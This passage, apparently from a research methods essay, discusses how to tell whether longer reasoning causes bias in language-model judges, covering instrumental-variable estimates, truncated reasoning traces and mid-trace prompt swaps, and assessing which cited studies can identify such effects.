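Turning the effect of a setting into an effect of length requires a further assumption. Suppose that low effort produces an average of 1,000 tokens and a bias of 0.6, while high effort produces 3,000 tokens and a bias of 0.4. Dividing the change in bias by the change in length gives

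(0.4 − 0.6) / (3,000 − 1,000) = −0.1 per 1,000 tokens

Statisticians call this an instrumental variable estimate. It is valid only if the setting affects bias solely through length, which is doubtful if higher effort also changes how the model reasons. The estimate is also unreliable if the setting barely changes the length, so researchers need to record both the token limit they request and the number of tokens the model writes, as in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

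Another option is to stop the same traces at several points and make the model answer each time. A trace that has already finished keeps its final answer, so every trace counts at every point. In the stopping-rule example, the bias would be 0 after one estimate, 0.5 after two and 0.75 after three. This would show that extra reasoning causes the bias, whereas sorting the traces by final length suggests the opposite. However, a model interrupted partway through its reasoning may answer differently than it would if given a small budget from the start.

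Restarting each partial trace with a changed prompt, as in the LessWrong project, can also show when a consideration begins to influence the answer. For a judge, the researcher could replace a vivid description of a risk with a plain one partway through the reasoning. If the swap no longer changed the verdict, the vivid wording would already have had its effect, and any later reasoning about the risk would not depend on the judge being able to reread that wording.

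By these standards, the correlations in *More Thinking, More Bias* and the odds ratios in *BiasTrace* can't identify an effect of length. The effort comparison by Betley and colleagues and the controlled experiments on grades by Gema and colleagues can identify the effect of a setting. More effort made Claude models less biased by the bet, but larger reasoning budgets made Claude Opus 4 rely more on weak predictors of grades.
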